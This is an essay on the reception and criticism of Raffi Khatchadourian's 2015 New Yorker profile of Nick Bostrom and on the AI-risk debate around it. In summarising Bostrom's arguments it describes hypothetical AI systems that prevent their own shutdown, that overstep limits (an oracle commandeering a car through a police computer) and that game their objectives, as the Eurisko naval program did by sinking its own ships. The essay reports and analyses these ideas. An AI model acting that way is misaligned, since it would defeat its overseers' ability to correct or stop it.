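# Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention": Reception, Criticism and Influence on AI-Risk Journalism

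## The article and the coverage that preceded it

Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) is a long magazine article about the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom and his argument that artificial intelligence could one day surpass humanity and cause its extinction. *The New Yorker* printed it in the issue dated 23 November 2015, with the subtitle "Will artificial intelligence bring us utopia or destruction?" The magazine ran it under "A Reporter at Large" rather than "Profiles", which fits because, although the article follows Bostrom, much of it concerns the field he was trying to persuade. The article was online by Monday 16 November, when one blog reproduced its opening and a newsletter item, NextDraft's *Barbied Wire*, linked to the full text. The web page has a second title, "The Philosopher of Doomsday", so both titles refer to the same article.

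Khatchadourian had been a staff writer at the magazine since 2008, according to EVN Media Fest's speaker biography, *Raffi Khatchadourian*. He was best known for a 2010 profile of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. *Times’s Act Two Profile of Assange* (2010), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, called that profile "the definitive read" on its subject.

Bostrom, then forty-two, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that he had founded in 2005 and would run until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Khatchadourian calls it a *Times* best-seller; more exactly, it ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times*'s science best-seller list for August 2014. Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, recommended it.

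### The ideas in the book

Bostrom uses *superintelligence* to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every domain. A chess program does not qualify, because it excels in only one. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, suggested in 1965 how a superintelligence might arise. Because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine that did it better than people would design a better machine, which would design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers called it the Singularity, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

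Bostrom thinks progress could surprise people even without such an explosion. In a scenario that Khatchadourian retells, researchers work for decades to bring a machine up to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot. The last step, from idiot to genius, may be trivial because the two brains are almost identical, and nobody would feel alarmed until the process was nearly over.

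A capable machine could be dangerous without malice, because certain intermediate steps would help it achieve any objective, even winning a game. These include gathering resources, inventing technology and making sure that nobody turns it off. Bostrom calls them *instrumental goals*, and a machine that pursued them might be as indifferent to people as people are to ants. Khatchadourian illustrates this with Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches. It easily beat its human opponents in a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. Its opponents insisted on a change of rules, but it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was nowhere near superintelligent, so the example shows only that a program can satisfy its objective in ways its makers would never have chosen.

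The *control problem* is how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. Bostrom doubts that restricting the machine to answering questions, as an "oracle," would make it safe. For example, an oracle asked whether a DeLorean could be converted into a time machine might impound one through a police computer to test its hypotheses. Bostrom also expects that solving the control problem will take longer than building the machine. Failure would pose an *existential risk*, his term from a 2002 paper for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Khatchadourian reproduces Bostrom's calculation that even a tiny reduction in such a risk outweighs almost any other good.

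### Omens, The Machines, Mission Control

The article has three titled parts. "Omens" begins with the success of Bostrom's 2014 book and the irritation it caused among AI researchers. It then moves to Oxford, where Khatchadourian waited in a hallway between meeting rooms that FHI had named after two Soviet officers who each averted a nuclear catastrophe. Bostrom arrived at two in the afternoon and went out to shop for the vegetable smoothie he drank instead of lunch. The article then turns to his biography. An only child in Helsingborg, he hated school. In 1989 he found an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library, read it in a forest clearing, and began educating himself. In 1996, as a graduate student in London, he discovered the online discussion group of the Extropians. They were a libertarian branch of *transhumanism*, the movement to overcome human limits such as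 ageing and death through technology. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic. Khatchadourian presents the book as a late response to ideas Bostrom encountered in those years.

The rest of "Omens" uses the question of extraterrestrial life to consider humanity's chances of survival. The galaxy holds billions of Earth-like planets, many of them far older than Earth. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could colonise the galaxy in twenty million years, yet nobody has seen any sign of colonists. He infers that something must usually stop lifeless matter from developing into a spacefaring civilisation. He calls this obstacle a Great Filter, and asks whether humanity has already got past it. Finding life on Mars would be bad news, because life that arose twice in one solar system is probably common, and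 the filter would then more likely lie ahead. Bostrom fears that it may be a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them.

"The Machines" goes back to 1955, when three mathematicians and an I.B.M. programmer proposed a summer project on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College. Khatchadourian argues that AI researchers stopped asking what success would mean after early programs failed outside the laboratory, funders turned away, and the field broke the grand problem into narrow ones such as vision and speech. Outsiders took up the question, among them Bostrom, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whom Khatchadourian doesn't name. The section then covers a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, in California, the book's argument, and the dispute over timing. Edward Feigenbaum,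 an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook and a supporter of Bostrom, answered such confidence with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard read the remark, took a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

"Mission Control" returns to FHI, which shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Khatchadourian sat in on a whiteboard session there about whether a famine could set off a chain of events ending in extinction. He then covers a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and the rise of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The longest scene is a meeting at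 the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom spoke, Demis Hassabis showed what his company DeepMind could do, and Bostrom talked with the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The article ends with Bostrom walking through St James's Park, where he wonders what a civilisation of digital minds would be like but declines to say.

### The claim of a shrinking gulf

Before he reaches the Royal Society, Khatchadourian writes that the gulf between the transhumanists and the scientific community "was slowly shrinking", the claim that connects the article's three parts. He supports it by contrasting two meetings held six years apart.

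Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had convened the Asilomar meeting at the end of February 2009. Horvitz and Selman's (2009) official interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Khatchadourian's account is accurate but slightly softer. He includes the scepticism, the call for more technical work and the worry about "a perception of urgency" among outsiders, but omits the panel's suggestion that scientists should tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

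The mood was different in Puerto Rico, where Max Tegmark, an M.I.T. physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, brought AI researchers together with people worried about their work. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave ten million dollars for research, and the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk announced the gift on 15 January (CSER, 2015). Khatchadourian notes that researchers applied for the money instead of mocking Musk. Fortune (2015) reported that by July, 37 research groups had shared seven million dollars in grants from a joint initiative of Musk, the non-profit Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute.

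The article is most persuasive on deep learning, which emerged between the two meetings. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of M.I.T. predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that captioned photographs. DeepMind's program, given only the goal of improving its score, played seven Atari games, beat all earlier algorithms in six of them and reached superhuman level in three. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon told Khatchadourian that he no longer saw "gaping holes" in the field's understanding, as he had twenty-five years before.

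Khatchadourian did not witness the Puerto Rico meeting. The organisers' account, Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), states that no media were present and that participants could not share one another's remarks without permission, so his version must rest on interviews and documents. He quotes several people who attended. Russell, Mitchell, Poggio and Bart Selman of Cornell all appear in the conference photograph. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Selman and Mitchell as members of the earlier panel, along with Horvitz, David McAllester and Oren Etzioni, whom Khatchadourian also quotes.

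Selman, one of those witnesses, had already drawn the contrast in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference. Under the heading "Change in Perception", he compared the 2009 panel with the present. He recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency, but said that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. He added that there was no consensus on what to do about it. The article's central storyline was therefore circulating, at least among insiders, ten months before publication.

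It is harder to say how far the gulf had narrowed. Within days of the conference, Selman told a reporter in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and a research topic for "a few people". In March, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio complained in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) that claims of extreme danger confused the public and might provoke attacks on scientists. A signature on the letter or a grant application is good evidence that a researcher thought safety worth studying, but weak evidence that the researcher shared Bostrom's fears. Khatchadourian more or less concedes this when he writes that most researchers were busy with privacy, unemployment, weaponry and driverless cars, and that Bostrom's first reaction was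 dismay that such concerns might displace the longer-term ones.

### Coverage before November 2015

The article's nearest forerunner is "Omens", an essay that Ross Andersen published in the online magazine *Aeon* in February 2013 after visiting Bostrom in Oxford. Khatchadourian's opening part has the same title. Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), a blogger's account of the essay, mentions the teenage Bostrom and his German anthology, the Great Filter, and Bostrom's hope that a rover would find no life on Mars, with a vertebrate fossil being the really bad case. Andersen also described how a chapter on AI outgrew a planned book on existential risks and became a separate book, and he explained the "genie" and "oracle" machines, in a passage excerpted in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* on the blog kottke.org. All of this is in the *New Yorker* article too.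 Both reporters were interviewing a man with a settled stock of stories and arguments, so the overlap does not prove that Khatchadourian borrowed anything. Andersen also let Robin Hanson, an associate of Bostrom's institute, explain the filter, but Hanson does not appear in the later article.

James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* followed in October 2013. It explained Good's idea and the route from human-level AI to superintelligence, and included interviews with researchers and futurists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded that month on *The New Yorker*'s website. He doubted Barrat's claim that any sufficiently complex machine with goals will try to preserve itself and gather resources, since the AI of the time did neither. But he allowed that machines' goals might change as they grew smarter. The magazine's readers could therefore have seen the instrumental-goals argument,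 and a decent objection to it, two years before Khatchadourian's piece.

Reviews of *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014 spread the argument further. *The Economist* thought the book speculative but valuable. In *The Guardian*, Caspar Henderson noted how limited existing machines were but advised against dismissing the possibility. In January 2015 the open letter moved the subject from book reviews into the news. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists about fifteen outlets that covered the letter, from the BBC to the *Financial Times*. Much of the coverage was poor. In an essay that month, the computer scientist Michael Littman (2015) complained of "harrowing headlines", and *Popular Science* objected that CNET and the BBC had quoted none of the researchers behind the letter. Better work included Robert McMillan's story for *Wired*, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the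 World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), which described Musk on stage at the closed conference.

The most popular treatment was probably *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a series of two long posts on Urban's blog, Wait But Why. The first appeared on 22 January and had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second came out. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed Singularity Institute, judged the posts "probably now among the most-read introductions to the topic" since Kurzweil's book. His *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) also corrected them at length. When Urban wrote that scientists had emulated a flatworm's brain, Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." He also objected to Urban's date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, which pooled several surveys, some of them mostly of people outside the field.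 The most-cited AI scientists had given a median of 2050, which is also the date Khatchadourian gives, from Bostrom's poll.

Readers who had followed the earlier coverage would have found few new ideas in *The Doomsday Invention*, but Khatchadourian added first-hand reporting on Bostrom. He watched him work and argue, followed him to London, and noticed at the Royal Society that he wore a leather ankle band engraved with contact details for the company that will freeze his body when he dies. Khatchadourian also interviewed at least nine AI researchers by name. Popular Science had already put researchers on the record, largely to rebut the alarm. Khatchadourian included Feigenbaum and Etzioni, who thought the matter remote, Russell, who did not, and people with views in between, which the January headlines had left out. McAllester, who had led the long-term group at Asilomar, did not predict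 a catastrophe, but he told Khatchadourian he was uncomfortable calling it ninety-nine per cent certain that people were safe for fifty years: "That feels like hubris to me."

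## How readers and AI-safety groups responded in 2015

About a dozen responses are known from the article's first six weeks, most of them short posts on blogs and in newsletters. The people who wrote them chose to respond, and several already followed Bostrom or had ties to him. The responses are therefore decent evidence of what in the article interested such readers, but poor evidence of what the magazine's wider readership thought, because someone who gave up on the article halfway had little reason to post about it.

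### Groups with a stake in the article

On 17 November, the day after the article appeared online, Ariel Conn (2015) called it "a highly recommended read" in *From The New Yorker*, a post on the Future of Life Institute's website. Conn mentioned that Bostrom sat on the institute's science advisory board and that the article covered the institute's Puerto Rico conference and quoted Max Tegmark about it, so readers could see that the praise was not independent.

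Conn's post recommending the article covers existential risk, the Great Filter, the AI chapter that grew into a book, and the researchers who now agreed that safety work should begin early. It leaves out transhumanism, although Khatchadourian calls Bostrom "arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher today". It also leaves out Feigenbaum, Etzioni and the other researchers who thought the danger remote. The institute was trying to win over mainstream scientists and may have preferred to omit both.

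The *EA Newsletter* (2015) of 23 November, which reported on the effective altruism movement, called the article a "mammoth profile", a comment only on its length. The item appeared as news about FHI, among updates from the movement's organisations. The movement also had an interest in this coverage because FHI shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The item mentioned that Khatchadourian had been nominated for a National Magazine Award in profile writing, though the nomination was for earlier work. The 14 December edition reported that *Foreign Policy* had named Bostrom one of its 100 "Global Thinkers" of 2015.

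The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the renamed Singularity Institute, did not list Khatchadourian's article in its December newsletter, although it listed the *Foreign Policy* honour and a *Washington Post* series, according to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's December Newsletter Is Live*. MIRI's staff almost certainly knew about the article, since MIRI (2015) reported in the same newsletter that they had just spent a week in Britain exchanging ideas with FHI. They also had no general objection to profiles of Bostrom, because the following summer they recommended one in the *Financial Times* as "good", in a newsletter reposted as *MIRI August 2016 Newsletter* (2016). They may have judged that the *New Yorker* article contained nothing their subscribers needed, but one omission is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

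European Speakers, a speakers' agency with a more obvious interest in the article, publicised it that month in *Nick Bostrom speaks to The New Yorker*. To its credit, the agency repeated that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible. But it misstated the article's main claim, that humanity risks extinction if it does not manage the development of AI carefully. After describing a machine that improves itself beyond human ability, the agency wrote, without any condition, "Humanity will have engineered its own extinction."

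Bostrom seems to have made no comment on the profile beyond linking to it. His home page still lists it as "New Yorker profile (old)", ahead of his biography and CV, for visitors who want more background. He probably would not link to it if he thought it was badly wrong, although he may have meant "old" as a mild warning.

### The LessWrong open thread

The fullest discussion, though still brief, took place on LessWrong, the web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for the rationalist community, where people had been debating AI risk for years. It appeared in *Open thread, Nov. 16* (2015), a weekly page for anything worth saying but "not worth its own post". Ross Andersen's earlier essay on Bostrom had its own post, *Well written article on the future of humanity*. The difference may be chance, since any member could start a post, but a magazine article about Bostrom was also less of a novelty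 by 2015.

The member who raised the article thought it "an interesting and well-done overview" for a general audience. It covered the Fermi paradox (why nobody has seen signs of aliens), the Great Filter, the intelligence explosion, uploading minds into computers, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Regulars would already know most of this. The member also wrote that Khatchadourian had "unfortunately" named neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong.

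This is correct, but Khatchadourian does mention the Singularity Institute's "primary founder", a former member of the Extropians' online group who went on to publish steadily about the technology's risks. The description fits Yudkowsky, though nobody in the exchange pointed this out. LessWrong does not appear, except perhaps as part of what Khatchadourian calls a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem".

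Strangely, the article names a friend of Bostrom's from graduate school but not the AI-safety community's best-known writer. A newcomer would learn that someone in Silicon Valley had written at length about the dangers of AI, but not whom to look up. Khatchadourian does make clear that Bostrom did not invent these ideas alone. He says that *Superintelligence* "is not intended as a treatise of deep originality" and that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought.

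Another member answered the remark about names with the maxim that a person can do unlimited good by not caring who gets the credit. Others doubted that credit was the issue. The first commenter then explained that they had not meant the remark as a complaint, but had been looking for the two names while reading and thought others might be too. "No article can cover everything," they added, and called this one great.

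Much of the remaining discussion was about Bostrom's habits. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom chewed nicotine gum after reading that it might sharpen thinking, and that he had briefly tried the stimulant modafinil. One member was amused to see both substances "pop up" and wondered whether to feel proud, and another had just started using the gum.

A longer dispute began when a reader noticed that two passages about handshakes seemed to conflict. Early in the article, Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom, as a precaution against illness, "avoids handshakes and wipes down silverware beneath a tablecloth". Near the end, at the Royal Society, Bostrom "shook a few hands". The reader supposed that a rational person would shake hands when manners required it, and could use an antibacterial wipe afterwards, out of sight. Someone else objected that the chance of a serious infection was too small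 to justify the trouble. Another commenter suggested that Bostrom did shake hands but had merely told the reporter that he preferred not to, and that "the reporter exaggerated".

The text gives little support for that suspicion. A man who tends to avoid handshakes may still shake a few at a reception where he is one of the speakers. Khatchadourian also describes Bostrom using his elbow to press the button that opened the institute's front door, which suggests that the caution was real. But Khatchadourian does not say whether he saw the business with the silverware or heard about it, so he may have exaggerated. These readers spent longer on this very small discrepancy than on any of Bostrom's arguments, which lends some support to the complaint that profiles favour personality over argument. The same members did discuss technical questions elsewhere in the thread, where they argued at length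 about whether neural networks were "voodoo" that even their makers could not understand.

### Newsletters, blogs and a science forum

Two newsletters that recommend online reading, neither with an apparent stake in the article, featured it immediately but did not evaluate it. The Browser's *Nick Bostrom, Fingerprints, Cynthia Payne, Islamic State, Cars, Class, Antidepressants, Containers* (2015) put it first in a day's selection and gave its length as 12,400 words. Its summary says Bostrom worries that "the robots will have no further use for humans", though his argument does not depend on robots. NextDraft noted that Bostrom had "several big name believers" and followed the item with one about Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded children's conversations.

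The strongest praise came from the blog Afflictor, where *Courage And Spiritual Nobility Are No Match For Machines* called the article "the best profile yet of the philosopher". The blogger did not name the other profiles, so the ranking is hard to assess. The post's one criticism was of Khatchadourian's statement that Bostrom prefers to act as "a cartographer rather than a polemicist". The blogger replied that Bostrom is "clearly both", but Khatchadourian had made nearly the same point in the rest of his sentence, where he senses an argument taking shape beneath the mapping of scenarios, "and perhaps a fear of being forthright about it".

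The post also discussed an idea that most other readers ignored, Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that possible technology could provide. Khatchadourian explains it by imagining that history starts again. The industrial revolution might come at another time or place, or never come as a single event, but after a hundred thousand years the same inventions would probably exist. This is why Bostrom thinks the very distant future may be easier to predict than the next few decades. The blogger's paraphrase, that continued existence "means most visions will be realized", goes too far, because the conjecture covers only what is technically possible and many visions are not.

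A physicist who often met Bostrom at conferences quoted the same idea in a blog post on 23 November and praised the article warmly. The physicist was surprised to learn from it that Bostrom dislikes science fiction. The physicist regarded most futurism as entertainment and thought hard scientists were especially sceptical of long-range prediction, but made an exception for Bostrom, whom the physicist saw as careful but still willing to consider speculative possibilities.

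Malcolm Pollack, a blogger who had written about Bostrom before, recommended the article, and one reader enjoyed it on Christmas morning. Pollack had spent a week in 2012 at Singularity University, a school for enthusiasts of fast technological change, and remembered being the pessimist in every seminar. A lecturer there had said that anyone who can see the road ahead isn't going fast enough. Pollack wrote that Bostrom "very wisely I think, wants better headlights." Pollack also singled out a video in the web version as a chilling metaphor for ideas that are dangerous to spread. Bostrom had hinted at the same worry when he hesitated to let Khatchadourian watch a meeting at FHI.

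On the small science forum Scivillage, one user posted an excerpt from the article on 16 November, and another replied two days later with a passage from *Superintelligence*. The passage supplies a missing number that readers need to follow one of the article's arguments, though neither user pointed this out. Khatchadourian describes a future with "trillions of digital minds". He reports Bostrom's reasoning that, if such a future has even a one per cent chance of happening, reducing an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times the value of a billion present-day lives.

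The calculation doesn't work with trillions of minds. A billionth of a billionth of one per cent is 10⁻²⁰, and multiplying by the one per cent chance gives 10⁻²². Even a thousand trillion minds, or 10¹⁵, would then give an expected gain of one ten-millionth of a life, if each mind counts as one life. The stated value is 10²⁰ lives, which would require 10⁴² minds. The passage on the forum shows how Bostrom reaches numbers of that size. He supposes that a spacefaring civilisation's computers could perform 10⁸⁵ operations in total. Emulating one human brain takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a hundred years of experience takes roughly 10²⁷ operations. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives, far more than the argument needs. Whether or not such numbers should guide anyone's decisions, "trillions" makes the argument look like a mistake in arithmetic.

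Two bloggers disagreed with Bostrom the day after publication. Bill Benzon, in *Horikoshi among us today* (2015), wrote that Bostrom was wrong about the prospects of superintelligent machines, but put off explaining why. He was interested in the conversation at the Royal Society in which Geoffrey Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", an echo of Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb. Benzon compared Hinton to Jiro Horikoshi, who designed the Zero fighter plane for Japan. One can take that conversation seriously and still reject Bostrom's thesis, because governments could terrorise people with machines far less capable than a superintelligence.

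Stowe Boyd, who writes about the future of work, quoted Khatchadourian's complaint that headlines promised either doom or a reprieve from it. Boyd predicted an outcome in between, in which AI would speed up "the hollowing out of work" but not become Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. He argued that machines could do damage without superintelligence if they were somewhat better than people at things people do badly. Khatchadourian mentions unemployment only in passing, in a list of researchers' more immediate concerns, so Boyd had found a gap in the article. His argument is a weaker objection to Bostrom, since AI could first take people's jobs and later become dangerous in the way Bostrom feared.

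## Criticisms of how it portrayed Bostrom and the AI-risk debate

Hardly anyone has published a criticism of the article itself. The closest is Stowe Boyd's suggestion in 2015 that the likely outcome lay somewhere between doom and reprieve. The other objections from that year were minor. More serious objections come from people who were criticising either Bostrom or later *New Yorker* articles about his circle. Khatchadourian's text also has several problems that nobody seems to have raised.

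### Personality over argument

Besides the smoothie and the nicotine gum, Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom keeps fourteen lamps in his office, plays audiobooks at two or three times normal speed, can be stubborn about the placement of a plant, and mostly sees his wife over Skype. Most of this is harmless colour. The problem is that Khatchadourian also uses Bostrom's character to explain his ideas. He finds a "longing for immortality" throughout Bostrom's articles, and quotes a friend from graduate school who traced Bostrom's interest in science to a desire to live forever. He also suggests that "transhumanist longings" may lie behind Bostrom's claims about what a superintelligence could do.

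Bostrom's hope that a machine will make him immortal doesn't show that his argument is wrong. It doesn't explain his call for caution either, since it gives him a reason to want the machine soon. If anything, his warnings should be slightly more credible because of it. The hope might explain the size of the powers he imagines, since a person who has waited twenty years for godlike technology may find it easy to believe in. Khatchadourian applies the phrase only to those powers, and allows that Bostrom may just have wanted to consider extreme cases. But he never asks whether the powers are possible. One of his examples is a machine that works out the nature of the universe by inspecting its own code, and any of the computer scientists he interviewed could have commented on that.

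One quotation is unfair to Bostrom. To show that parts of *Superintelligence* are too speculative to take seriously, Khatchadourian quotes a line in which Bostrom supposes that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and asks, "then what?" Bostrom's answer is that nobody would know. The score would not be enough to tell what the machine could do, or even whether it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, because it might only be good at IQ tests. Khatchadourian leaves out the next sentence, so Bostrom appears to be measuring machines in the silly way he was warning against.

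Effective altruists and rationalists also complained that two later *New Yorker* articles focused too much on personality. After Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled the philosopher William MacAskill in August 2022, Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours told colleagues that such profiles dwell on quirks, relationships and quarrels and neglect whether a person's ideas are true and important. A blogger similarly wrote in Delight Springs' *Eccentric Effective Altruists* (2022) that most philosophers they knew seemed more or less normal, but most of those who appeared in *The New Yorker* came across as "exceptionally eccentric". In *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, Covarrubias (2024) recommended Andrew Marantz's 2024 article about AI-safety circles as honest, balanced and funny, but added that Paul Crowley, who appears in it, objected mainly to its focus on the people interviewed instead of their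 ideas. Many effective altruists liked the 2022 profile too, so the complaint is more about the form than about hostile reporters.

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest funders, collapsed in November 2022. Lewis-Kraus then quoted Wiblin's complaint and answered it well, arguing that leaders with this attitude had discounted the available evidence about Bankman-Fried's ethics. Personality matters when people ask for money and trust, though it matters much less to whether a machine would resist being switched off.

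Khatchadourian handles that question better than the complaint suggests. He explains instrumental goals, oracles and the control problem in enough detail for a reader to disagree with them. He also quotes Russell and McAllester, who take the danger seriously and whom nobody in the article calls transhumanists. He could hardly have left transhumanism out, because Bostrom told him, "My background is transhumanism."

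### The charge of religion

Early in the article, Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and technology commentator, says it is a mistake even to call the disagreement a debate. "This is not an honest conversation," he tells Khatchadourian. In his view, people think they are discussing technology but are turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition, and they dramatise their beliefs with an end-of-days scenario. He adds that one does not want to criticise other people's religions.

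Lanier (2014) made a more interesting case a year earlier in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published by the website Edge. He mainly criticized the belief that computers are becoming people and will inevitably surpass us. He saw the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as a reaction to that belief, and he thought the belief itself did harm. In his view, it encourages researchers to promise too much, after which funding and careers collapse. It also leads people to defer to recommendation software, although nobody can tell how much the software measures their tastes and how much it manipulates them.

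Lanier's best example was automatic translation. It depends on new translations every day from millions of human translators, because slang and current events keep changing. If people picture the software as a free-standing mind, they forget the translators, who receive nothing for their work. He compared this to religions in which people serve a god and the priesthood collects the benefit.

"The Doomsday Invention" includes Lanier's psychological criticism but not his economic one, perhaps because he did not repeat the latter in his interview. The printed criticism is weaker as a result, because it concerns only what believers feel, which is harder to check than who gets paid for a translation. Lanier returned to the theme in a later New Yorker essay, "There Is No A.I.," whose summary says that there are ways of controlling the technology, "but first we have to stop mythologizing it."

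Russell's reply comes much later in the article and is not addressed to Lanier. He says that Bostrom and others have described problems that superintelligence might cause, and "As far as I know, no one has proved why those are not real." He is partly right, because a belief can resemble a religion and still be true, so a critic has to find the faulty step. But Russell puts the whole burden of proof on the critics, and the same argument could be used to defend a belief in hell.

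Russell had done better in 2014, in a response to Lanier on Edge. He pointed out that a machine optimising an objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values, and the result may be terrible if people care about something they left out. This requires no consciousness, malice or god, and a programmer can watch it happen on a small scale, as when Eurisko sank its own damaged ships.

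Khatchadourian does not openly take sides, but he uses religious vocabulary that favours Lanier's theory, and a reader who skipped Lanier's paragraph could still absorb the theory from the wording. In the article, Bostrom travels the world with his "technological omens", has the status of "a sage" in Silicon Valley, tries to become "a seer" and writes with "messianic urgency". A powerful machine is "a digital god", and an uploaded mind is "a soul in the machine". Bostrom adds to this in the final scene by comparing a merger of digital minds to religious ideas of heaven.

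### The balance of experts

Khatchadourian writes that the people who see no problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". This could mean that the people who know most are not worried, or that people whose careers depend on AI have an interest in saying they are not. He reports that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, and he describes those who thought advances in AI might revive old ideas as "a respected minority". That was probably a fair impression of the field in 2015, but he had no figures for how many researchers were worried about the danger. The only poll result he gives is the median date of 2050 for human-level AI from Bostrom's survey, and he rightly calls such surveys unscientific. Bostrom and his co-author had approached the hundred most-cited researchers, and only 29 answered.

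Oren Etzioni, one of the article's sceptics, tried to supply a count the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his single question to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
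|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligent AI would arrive, not whether it was a threat. They objected that he had declared anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated everyone who chose a later date as unworried. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". They wrote that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

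Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered him saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Bostrom accepted. Etzioni still maintained that his article had offered unique data.

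Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni had measured. Their own figure is less reliable than it sounds, because it rests on 29 replies and "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. Headline writers also distorted such polls. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) seems to have presented the average probability that respondents gave for a catastrophe, about 18 per cent, as a share of experts. In a later poll, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same association, objected that asking the question in this way promotes the idea. He had a point, and it also applies to Etzioni's question, which steered respondents towards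 thinking about how far off superintelligence was.

Khatchadourian mistakenly writes that Bostrom's concerns depend "to a large degree" on timing. Etzioni saw the dispute that way, but Bostrom did not. Dafoe and Russell quote his statement that "no part of the argument" in his book requires a breakthrough to be near. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) likewise gives a later estimate for human-level AI than AI scientists tended to give. It still recommends starting early, on the grounds that the safety work would take several decades, as managing climate change does. Readers of the article could easily conclude that a distant date would make the problem unreal, when it would only affect how urgently people should begin.

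The sceptics' timelines have held up poorly. Edward Feigenbaum had called AI "eons away", and Etzioni had said that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. Seven years later ChatGPT could hold a conversation and write simple programs, and by 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work of AI research.

Etzioni admitted to Khatchadourian that he might be wrong, and asked to see the evidence. The fellows he surveyed have been more accurate so far. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and by March 2026 nobody had built a machine much smarter than the best people in practically every field. Nobody can check the majority's answer until 2041.

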